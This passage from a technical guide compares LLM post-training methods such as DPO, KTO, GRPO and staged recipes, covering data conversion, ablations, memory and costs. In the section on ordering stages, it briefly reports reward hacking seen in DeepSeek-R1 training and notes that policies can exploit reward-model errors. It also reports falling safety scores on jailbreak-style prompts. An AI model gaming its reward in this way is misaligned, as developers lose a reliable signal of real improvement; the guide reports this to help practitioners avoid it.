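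- **The judge's preferences are in doubt.** *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats AI labels as a biased stand-in for human ones, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. If a judge agrees with annotators on 80% of 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, which is enough to expose a poor judge.
- **The dataset is small.** If a human label costs $1 and an AI label 10 cents, replacing 300 human labels saves $270. Replacing 100,000 saves $90,000.

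Label-free training makes more sense when prompts are plentiful and the model is already right more than half the time. The developer still needs some labeled test questions to decide when to stop training, because in the study by He and colleagues the voting reward kept rising as the model got worse.

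## Converting and combining kinds of feedback

A short script can turn most kinds of feedback into another kind, so the company isn't limited to DPO for its 5,000 comparisons or to GRPO for its query tasks. Several experiments above depended on such a conversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs into labels for KTO, and Lanchantin and colleagues built DPO pairs from a checker's verdicts. Each conversion either discards information or assumes something that isn't in the original record.

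### What each conversion loses

| From | To | Method | What it loses or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Two labels | Mark the preferred response good and the rejected one bad | Assumes that the first is good enough and the second is not |
| Preference pair | Demonstration | Run SFT on the preferred response | Assumes it is better than what the model already writes; loses the contrast |
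| Labels on the same prompt | Preference pair | Match a good response with a bad one | Loses prompts on which all labels agree; assumes the raters had the same standard |
| Checker results | Preference pair | Match a passing response with a failing one | Loses tasks on which every response passed or every one failed; keeps the checker's errors |
| Ratings | Preference pair | Match a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one | Loses the size of the difference and whether either response was good |
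| Ratings | Labels | Call everything above a cutoff good | Loses differences on the same side of the cutoff; assumes raters use the scale alike |
| Preference pairs | Reward model | Fit the Bradley-Terry formula | Assumes one score explains every choice; adds errors that a policy can exploit |
| Labels | Reward model | Train a classifier to predict the label | Scores may reflect the topic or the rater as well as the response |

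The details of a conversion can matter as much as which conversion is chosen. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a common rule for turning ratings into pairs. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the developers averaged the ratings. They used the response with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. If the averages are 4.5, 4.25, 3.0 and 1.5, this rule may pair the 4.5 with the 4.25, which teaches the model very little.

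In *Olmo 3* (2025), the same institute, the Allen Institute for AI, repeated the procedure with newer models writing the responses. The new pairs gave an average score of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from its old dataset, probably because nearly all the responses were now good. Having weak models write some of the responses raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-rated response raised it to 57.4. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) dealt with the same problem by discarding pairs whose scores differed by 1 point or less.

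Four rated responses to one prompt can produce up to six preference pairs, but the extra pairs add little. The Tülu 3 team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts, and average performance stayed about the same.

A stricter conversion isn't always better either. For prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, the team used a program to keep only the pairs whose preferred response met every requirement, about 26,000 of some 66,000. Adding the filtered pairs raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by only 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the final recipe used the unfiltered pairs.

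Another method, which worked better on IFEval, turns demonstrations into preference pairs without anyone comparing two responses. The team took demonstrations of precise instruction following and had GPT-4o relax one requirement in each prompt. They then used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original prompt.

### Splitting the company's comparisons

Suppose the company wants to use all its human feedback in one KTO run. Splitting the 5,000 comparisons gives 5,000 good and 5,000 bad labels. Adding the customers' ratings brings the totals to 7,000 good and 5,500 bad. Under the rule from Ethayarajh and colleagues, with the good weight at 1, the bad weight should be between 0.85 and 1.27, so it can also be 1. With the ratings alone, the bad weight had to be at least 2.67.

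The labels are less reliable than these totals suggest. A customer might ask how to export a dashboard as a PDF. Reply A points to a menu that does not exist, and reply B says that exporting is impossible. Both are wrong, but the annotator reasonably chooses A because it at least says that exporting is possible. Splitting the pair gives A a "good" label, so KTO trains the policy to send customers to the nonexistent menu. DPO would also favor A over B, but it can lower its loss by making B less likely without making A more likely.

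To estimate how often this happens, the company has annotators judge each reply separately in 200 of the pairs. The table applies their results, which are invented for this example, to all 5,000 pairs.

| Replies in the pair | Share | Pairs | Wrong labels after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 50% | 2,500 | None |
| Both good | 30% | 1,500 | 1,500 good replies labeled bad |
| Both bad | 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 bad replies labeled good |

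A quarter of the 10,000 labels would be wrong, even though the annotators compared every pair correctly. The errors would probably also be systematic. Pairs of good replies are likely to come from easy questions and pairs of bad ones from hard questions, so training would discourage good answers to easy questions and encourage bad answers to hard ones, where the model needs to improve.

The company can fix this by having annotators mark whether each reply in every pair is good enough to send. In this example, they would correctly label 5,500 replies as good and 4,500 as bad. Without those labels, the company should keep its comparisons as pairs.

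To convert its 2,500 ratings into pairs, the company would have to sample a second reply to each rated question and have someone judge it.

Using the preferred responses from pairs as demonstrations can fail even when those responses are good. The Olmo 3 team ran SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, and the average score of its 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.3 to 64.5, with losses on all ten benchmarks. DPO, pairing the same responses with much worse ones, raised the average to 72.9. The team suspects that the preferred responses were weaker than those in the model's earlier SFT data. SFT had worked for Pan and colleagues, whose best responses were much better than their model's own.

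### Adding unpaired responses to a few pairs

A developer with few preference pairs often has many responses that nobody has judged, such as old SFT data. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes SSPO, a method that uses both. It learns a threshold between good and bad responses from the pairs, then uses that threshold to label the unpaired responses.

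The method scores each response as SimPO does, by $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. It estimates how these scores are distributed among the preferred and the rejected responses, then finds the threshold $\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest. It labels an unpaired response good if it scores above $\delta$ and bad if it scores below. The loss on an unpaired response has the same form as the BCO loss, with the SimPO score in place of the implicit reward, but the labels come from the policy's own probabilities instead of from people. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and $\delta = -1.3$. A response whose tokens each have a probability of 90% scores −1.05 and is labelled good, while one at 85% scores −1.63 and is labelled bad.

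Early in training, the threshold is unreliable because the scores of preferred and rejected responses overlap. The method therefore starts with all the weight on the pairs and gradually shifts weight to the unpaired responses. The weight on the pairs can fall as low as their share of the data, which is about 3% with 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses.

Lee and colleagues combined either 1% or 10% of the UltraFeedback pairs with responses from UltraChat, a set of demonstrations. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

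| Method | Uses the unpaired responses | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| KTO, on split pairs | No | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| SimPO plus SFT | Yes, all as good examples | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO plus SFT | Yes, all as good examples | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | Yes, with its own labels | 26.7 | 30.0 |

SSPO beat plain DPO by 9.7 and 12.0 points, but DPO with added SFT on the unpaired responses gained 9.5 and 11.5 of those points. The method's own labels added only the other 0.2 and 0.5, which could easily be chance. SSPO's lead over SimPO plus SFT, which uses the same loss on the pairs, was larger, at 1.6 and 2.7 points. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1% of the pairs, SSPO did no better than an earlier method that also labels its own data.

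The small gain over SFT makes sense, because the policy's probabilities contain no outside information about whether an unpaired response is good. UltraChat's responses are also meant for imitation, so it was reasonable to treat them all as good. SSPO's labels might help more with a mixture of good and bad responses, but this comparison did not test one. A developer with few pairs and many decent demonstrations should first try adding an SFT term to DPO, which is simpler and counteracts likelihood displacement.

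### Which data feed which stage

Large projects combine kinds of feedback by training in stages, each starting from the model produced by the previous stage. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 are among the best-documented examples.

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 Think 7B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT on 939,344 prompts | SFT on 2.27 million examples, mostly with reasoning from stronger models | SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning |
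| 2 | DPO on 271,409 pairs | DPO on 200,000 pairs, each from a strong and a weak model | GRPO with checkers |
| 3 | PPO with checkers on 29,946 prompts | A version of GRPO on 104,869 prompts, with checkers and a judge model | SFT on about 800,000 examples |
| 4 | | | GRPO with checkers and reward models |

The counts for Tülu 3 come from its own paper and differ from the RLHF Book's round figures.

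All three recipes begin with SFT. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open eight-stage recipe, gives the usual reason, that reinforcement learning can then use its compute to improve answers instead of basic formatting. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) starts every training sequence with SFT because the later stages need the model to put its answer in a fixed place.

DeepSeek skipped this stage for an earlier model, R1-Zero, running GRPO directly on the base model and rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so this very large model did not need demonstrations to learn to reason. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1's first SFT stage taught a more conversational style, and an extra reward for staying in one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered performance.

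In R1's third stage, the developers converted feedback from checkers into demonstrations by sampling responses from the GRPO-trained model and keeping the good ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), this SFT stage started from the base model and used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The final model therefore learned the skill from text rather than inheriting the trained parameters, and the developers could mix in examples of writing and general questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow a similar recipe.

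The last stage combined three kinds of feedback. Checkers scored answers to reasoning tasks. One reward model scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 preference pairs that DeepSeek-V3, not people, had judged. Another scored safety and was trained on 106,000 responses labeled safe or unsafe.

### Removing or swapping a stage

A single sequence of stages cannot show how much each one contributes, because every stage inherits the effects of those before it. The Olmo 3 team therefore trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with some stages left out:

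| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone raised the score by 2.6 points, RLVR alone by 1.8 and both together by 4.0, so the gains nearly add up. Leaving DPO out of the combination lowered the score by 2.2 points, and leaving out RLVR lowered it by 1.4. DPO helped most with code, while RLVR helped most with following precise instructions, which its checkers rewarded directly. Each version was run only once, so differences of a point or so on a single benchmark mean little.

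The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when given up to 32 attempts. That may explain why it was a better starting point for RLVR, which mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do sometimes.

Most of Tülu 3's improvement after SFT came from the preference stage. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR. At 70 billion parameters, RLVR left the average unchanged at 76.2. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage covered more kinds of task than Tülu 3's and used over three times as many prompts.

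The team also tried other methods in the preference stage. In an early test on UltraFeedback, the SFT model scored 55.7, ordinary DPO 55.2, PPO with a reward model at most 55.5, and SimPO at most 52.9. A version of DPO that divides each response's gain by its length scored 57.3 with some settings but as low as 46.8 with others, so the settings mattered more than the choice of method. In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO scored slightly below DPO.

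In Tülu 3, RLVR eventually reached the same training reward whether it started from the SFT model or the DPO model. The policy had to move further from its starting point when it began as the SFT model, and starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave better test scores.

Combining two sources of preferences within one stage can also help. Olmo 3's non-reasoning model averaged 57.4 across nine benchmarks after DPO on pairs rated by a GPT judge, 57.6 on pairs from a strong and a weak model, and 60.4 on a mixture. More than two-thirds of the mixture's lead over the strong-and-weak pairs came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Changes on the other eight ranged from −0.9 to +4.4 points.

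### Preferences before or after checkers

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 train on preference pairs before they use checkers, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Rufus-Air leave human or AI preferences until the end. The order differs partly because they use preferences in different ways. DPO on stored responses works best before a long run of reinforcement learning has changed what the policy writes, while a reward model can score new responses at any stage.

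DeepSeek's developers saw reward hacking when they trained for longer on preference rewards, so they used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They used no reward models for reasoning tasks. The Tülu 3 team had a related problem when it added a reward model's score to the checker's output during RLVR. The results were noisier and the GSM8K score was lower than with the checker alone.

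*Rufus-Air* puts preferences last because they shape open-ended answers, for which no strict checker exists. This order also lets the developer correct tone and style after the stages that did not target them. The Olmo 3 ablation removes stages but never reverses their order, so it is stronger evidence for including DPO than for putting DPO before RLVR.

### Gains that the next stage undoes

A rising average can hide large losses. These scores come from the papers on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3:

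| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, PopQA (facts) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

Tülu 3's safety score fell at both later stages. Much of the drop came from one set of prompts that try to trick the model into harmful answers, where its score fell from 88.3 to 62.0. Its score on a test that also penalizes refusing harmless requests rose slightly, from 90.4 to 93.3, so the model had become more willing to answer in general. The reinforcement learning stage used only mathematics and precise instructions, and its reward did not favor refusing harmful requests.

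Olmo 3.1 Instruct lost 9.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 while improving greatly at mathematics, even though its reinforcement learning data included chat. Longer training can widen the gap between chat and other skills. When the team extended reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps, the model's score on a hard test of following precise instructions rose by about 20 points, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by about 5.

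More data in the preference stage can do similar damage. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic test peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then began to decline while mathematics scores were still improving. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs.

The best model after one training stage may not be the best starting point for the next. Preferred responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, so DPO makes models wordy. The Olmo 3 team limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in its chat pairs, which lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, especially in mathematics. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained on the limited pairs did better than the one trained without the limit. The team suggests that the model's shorter answers made better use of the fixed limit on response length. The team also ran reinforcement learning from two DPO models,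 one with the best average score and one whose answers read better, and chose between them afterward.

Keeping some of the earlier tasks in later stages can protect earlier gains. When the Olmo 3 team ran reinforcement learning on precise instructions alone, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Training on a mixture of tasks reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval 2 score high. Lanchantin and colleagues got a similar result by training on mathematics and chat together. Merging specialist models by distillation avoids training in sequence. Whichever approach the company takes, it should rerun its tests for product answers, queries and refusals after every stage and save each stage's model, so that it can go back if a later stage does more harm than good.

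## Engineering effort and cost

To run DPO on its 5,000 comparisons, the company needs a data file, a short script and one or two GPUs, the processors used to train language models. GRPO on the query tasks takes more work because the model has to write queries, run them and learn from the results in a continuous loop. At this scale, the computing bill for either method is small, and data and staff time cost far more.

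### What each method needs

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With the widely used Adam optimizer, each parameter needs about 16 bytes during training: 2 for the working copy, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that set the size of each update. A frozen model, which is run but not updated, needs about 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen. One Nvidia H100, a common GPU for this work, has 80 GB.

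The methods that generate responses also need an inference engine, a program built to produce text quickly, which usually holds its own copy of the policy. If the responses contain code, the checker should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a destructive query does no harm. The table shows the memory for an 8-billion-parameter policy, assuming any other models are the same size. It excludes the memory for the text being processed, which grows with response length.

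| Method | Models in memory | Memory | Generates responses during training | Extra services | Settings that most need tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | 128 GB | No | None | Learning rate, number of passes |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | 144 GB | No | None | Learning rate, β, number of passes |
| KTO | Policy, reference model | 144 GB | No | None | Learning rate, β, label weights |
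| Rejection sampling | Policy | 128 GB | Only between rounds | Inference engine, checker, sandbox | Samples per task, limit on easy examples, number of rounds |
| GRPO with a checker, no KL penalty | Policy, copy for generation | 144 GB | Yes | Inference engine, checker, sandbox | Learning rate, group size, length limit, task difficulty |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value model, reference model, reward model, copy for generation | 304 GB | Yes | Inference engine | The same as GRPO, plus β and the value model's learning rate |

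PPO needs the most memory because it trains two models at once, the policy and the value model that estimates the average reward. The developer also has to train a reward model first.

LoRA reduces all these figures because it trains only a small set of added weights. With LoRA, an 8-billion-parameter model needs little more than 16 GB of memory, plus the memory used to process the text, so it fits on one H100.

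### Saving memory on the reference model

DPO and KTO use the reference model only to compute log-probabilities for stored responses. The responses and the reference model stay the same during training, so a program can compute these numbers once, save them and unload the reference model. For the company's comparisons, that means saving 10,000 numbers. KTO also needs the log-probabilities of the mismatched responses it uses to estimate $z_0$, so the records have to stay in a fixed order.

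Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* lists cases in which its program cannot save memory by computing the reference model's log probabilities before training. These include streamed datasets, images and a reference model that the developer updates during training. This option also cannot run alongside Liger Kernel, an add-on that cuts memory use by 60%, so a developer has to choose one or the other.

With LoRA, switching off the added weights turns the policy back into the reference model, so training doesn't need a second copy, but it still has to process each response twice. SFT, SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model, and neither does GRPO when $\beta$ is zero. Online DPO and GRPO with a KL penalty need the reference model throughout training, because the policy keeps generating new responses whose probabilities can't be computed in advance.

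### Keeping a run stable

Offline methods are simpler to run but can still fail. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge. They made it more stable by increasing Adam's epsilon, a small constant that stops the optimizer from making full-sized updates when the gradient is close to zero. This slowed learning, and they suggest compensating with a higher learning rate.

One difficulty specific to KTO is that it estimates $z_0$ from only the few examples that the program processes together. Hugging Face recommends processing at least four at a time. It also advises a learning rate of at most $10^{-6}$ for most models when $\beta$ is 0.1. KTO's developers suggest starting at five times that rate, so the company should test both.

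Generating more responses per prompt takes proportionally more compute, but Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from using more than eight for GRPO. Their online DPO runs trained on only two responses per prompt, so each training step used less GPU memory than a GRPO step.

GRPO can also leave hardware idle while it waits for the slowest response in a batch, a problem that offline methods avoid. If 63 of 64 responses take 20 seconds and the last takes two minutes, most of the hardware sits idle for 100 seconds. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by updating the policy while the inference engine is still generating responses, but some responses then come from a slightly older version of the policy.

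Lambert also describes a problem with the inference engine and the training program computing slightly different probabilities for the same model. A difference of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, would compound to a factor of 7.4 over 2,000 tokens. In practice the errors partly cancel, but the mismatch can still destabilize training.

### A budget for one small model

Suppose the company trains Qwen3-8B with LoRA on Tinker, a hosted service. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* gives the late-2026 prices for this model per million tokens: $0.195 for reading prompts, $0.60 for generating text and $0.44 for training. The budget depends on these assumptions:

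- Every prompt has 200 tokens, and every reply in the comparisons has 300.
- DPO makes one pass over the 5,000 pairs. The service charges the training price for computing the reference model's probabilities, as it does for any pass that a training program requests.
- GRPO runs for 300 steps. Each step samples eight queries for each of eight tasks, which makes 64 responses per step and 19,200 in total.
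- GRPO has no KL penalty, trains on every response once and gets no discount for repeated prompts.
- A query takes 300 tokens if the model answers directly and 2,000 if it reasons first.

| | DPO | GRPO, direct answers | GRPO, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens read for generation | 0 | 3.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Tokens generated | 0 | 5.8 million | 38.4 million |
| Tokens trained on, including prompts | 5 million | 9.6 million | 42.2 million |
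| Tokens scored by the reference model | 5 million | 0 | 0 |
| Cost | $4.40 | $8.43 | $42.37 |

GRPO costs about twice as much as DPO when the queries are short and almost ten times as much when the model reasons first, so the difference depends more on response length than on the method. The 300 steps cover 2,400 prompts, so each of the company's 1,000 tasks appears two or three times.

Adding a KL penalty to the GRPO reasoning run costs another $18.59, because the reference model has to score every response. If, in half the groups, every response gets the same result, skipping those groups in training saves $9.29, but the company still pays to generate their responses.

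Grading with a judge model instead of the checker can cost more than training. Suppose the company trains on short product replies, and GPT-OSS-120B grades each one by reading 1,000 tokens and writing 500. At the same service's prices, grading 19,200 replies costs $14.40, while generating them and training on them costs $8.43.

Cost also depends on model size. On Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the most expensive model on the list, the DPO run would cost $320 and the GRPO run with reasoning would cost about $2,335.

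### Reported run times

The budget covers one successful run, but published projects usually train longer and on more data. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used LoRA with three methods and estimated the time for three passes through the data with each. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports GRPO runs on models of several sizes. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives times for reinforcement learning on models that use tools or interpret images. The table also includes Hugging Face's example KTO run and the extended reinforcement learning run from *Olmo 3*. It prices every GPU at $2 an hour, the Olmo 3 team's price for an H100, although H200s are newer and may cost more.

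| Run | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, 0.5B model | 8 H100s | 30 minutes | 4 | $8 |
| SFT with LoRA | 1 H100 | 11 hours | 11 | $22 |
| DPO with LoRA | 1 H100 | 33 hours | 33 | $65 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 2 to 4 H100s | 80 hours | 160 to 320 | $320 to $640 |
| GRPO, 0.6B model | 8 H100s | 12 hours | 98 | $196 |
| GRPO, 8B model | 8 H100s | 38 hours | 307 | $613 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B and 8B models | 4 H200s | 60 to 72 hours | 240 to 288 | $480 to $576 |
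| Extended reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 224 GPUs | 21 days | 112,896 | $226,000 |

In the LoRA comparison, DPO took three times as long as SFT, and GRPO used 5 to 10 times as many GPU-hours as DPO. But reinforcement learning doesn't always use the most compute. For one released model, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours for SFT and 763 for reinforcement learning, which lasted 40 steps.

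That record leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs, which can take up much of the budget. The Olmo 3 team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Testing a range of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, but was spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. The team also lost at least one of the five days it spent on the first reinforcement learning runs for its 32-billion-parameter model.

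Testing the trained models also takes time. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, evaluating one model on all four tasks took 36 to 44 hours on one H100, longer than the DPO run. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that a large set of DPO experiments used 11,849 GPU-hours, 29% of them for evaluation. In the UltraFeedback experiments, evaluation took 454 GPU-hours and training took 507.

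At the largest developers, reinforcement learning now often costs more than pretraining. Lambert's December 2026 lecture says that big runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time, and compares three models:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
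| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate, because its developer did not publish the number of GPUs. The ratios overstate the computation in reinforcement learning, because GPUs spend much of the training time generating text and do not work at full capacity. Beam's run produced more than 100 million responses, so each took at most about four minutes of one GPU's time.

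### What the data cost

Collecting feedback costs the company far more than training on it. The amounts below depend on assumed times per item and assumed hourly wages of $30 for annotators and $100 for engineers.

| Feedback | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 comparisons | 3 minutes of an annotator's time each | $7,500 |
| 2,500 customer ratings | No cost to collect; 2 minutes for each of the 1,500 replies in the annotator check described earlier | $1,500 |
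| 1,000 query tasks with known results | 15 minutes of an engineer's time each | $25,000 |

The comparisons cost about 1,700 times as much as one DPO training pass on them. Running DPO 20 times with different settings would add only $88, so the company should not skimp on tuning after paying for annotation.

Labeling all 5,000 pairs with GPT-OSS-120B costs $7.50 if the model compares each pair twice, once in each order, and, as before, reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 per comparison. At that price, the company has little financial reason to limit the number of AI labels.

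A set of checkable tasks costs the most to build and also needs upkeep. If the company adds March orders to its test database, the stored answer of 1,284 becomes wrong and the checker starts rejecting correct queries. If the company stores a correct query for each task instead of a number, a program can recompute the answers after the data changes. An engineer still has to update the stored queries if the company renames a column. Comparisons and ratings also go out of date when the product changes, and the company can only discard or replace them.

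More elaborate tasks need more preparation. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* built its image data by querying one commercial model about 10,000 times to edit pictures and another about 10,000 times to check the edits. Lambert says that frontier developers train agents across roughly a million task environments, and that the learning signal comes mostly from this kind of data work.

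### Open-source tools

A developer rarely has to write a training program. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the index of the library's documentation, separates stable programs from experimental ones.

| Status | Programs |
|---|---|
| Stable | SFT, DPO, KTO, GRPO, RLOO (a method related to GRPO), reward models, distillation |
| Experimental | PPO, online DPO, ORPO, BCO and several others |

KTO became stable only recently. Hugging Face still listed it as experimental after version 1 of the TRL library came out in March 2026. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, whether a method is promoted to stable depends on how many people use it and how much work it takes to maintain, so the label does not measure how well the method performs. Hugging Face warns that any release may change or remove experimental programs without notice, so if the company uses BCO or online DPO, it should keep a copy of the version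 it tested.

Rejection sampling has no program of its own and uses the one for SFT.

### Hosted services

Until 2026, a small company could avoid most of this engineering by training OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI gave its customers this advice on choosing a method:

| Method | Suitable for | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Setting a format or tone, correcting failures to follow instructions | Adding new knowledge, tasks with subjective quality |
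| DPO | Tone, politeness and other subjective preferences | Completely new tasks, tasks without clear preferences |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Complex specialist tasks with measurable results | Tasks at which the model has no initial skill, or without clear feedback |

The advice on reinforcement fine-tuning agrees with the GRPO experiments, where a model that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. For DPO, OpenAI suggests thousands to tens of thousands of pairs and recommends running SFT on some of the preferred responses first. That step makes sense only if those responses are better than what the model already writes, since SFT on weaker ones made Olmo 3 worse. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists no method for unpaired labels such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the service never offered a direct way to train on them.

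OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model there, and on July 2 it excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

Even customers who can still fine-tune OpenAI's models have little reason to begin now. A fine-tuned model works only until OpenAI shuts down the model it is based on. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will be shut down on January 14, 2027, so a customer who trained one of them with DPO on the last possible day could use the result for about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI planned to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to the company's email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*.

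Microsoft kept GPT-4o fine-tuning available for longer on its Foundry platform, but only to customers who had started by March 31, 2026. It guaranteed training only until the end of September and will retire the fine-tuned models on March 31, 2027.

Services for open-weight models also retire old models. Thinking Machines retired 19 on June 12, 2026, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it elsewhere. If the company also keeps its data, checker and a copy of the weights it trained, it can move to another service or its own hardware without starting over.
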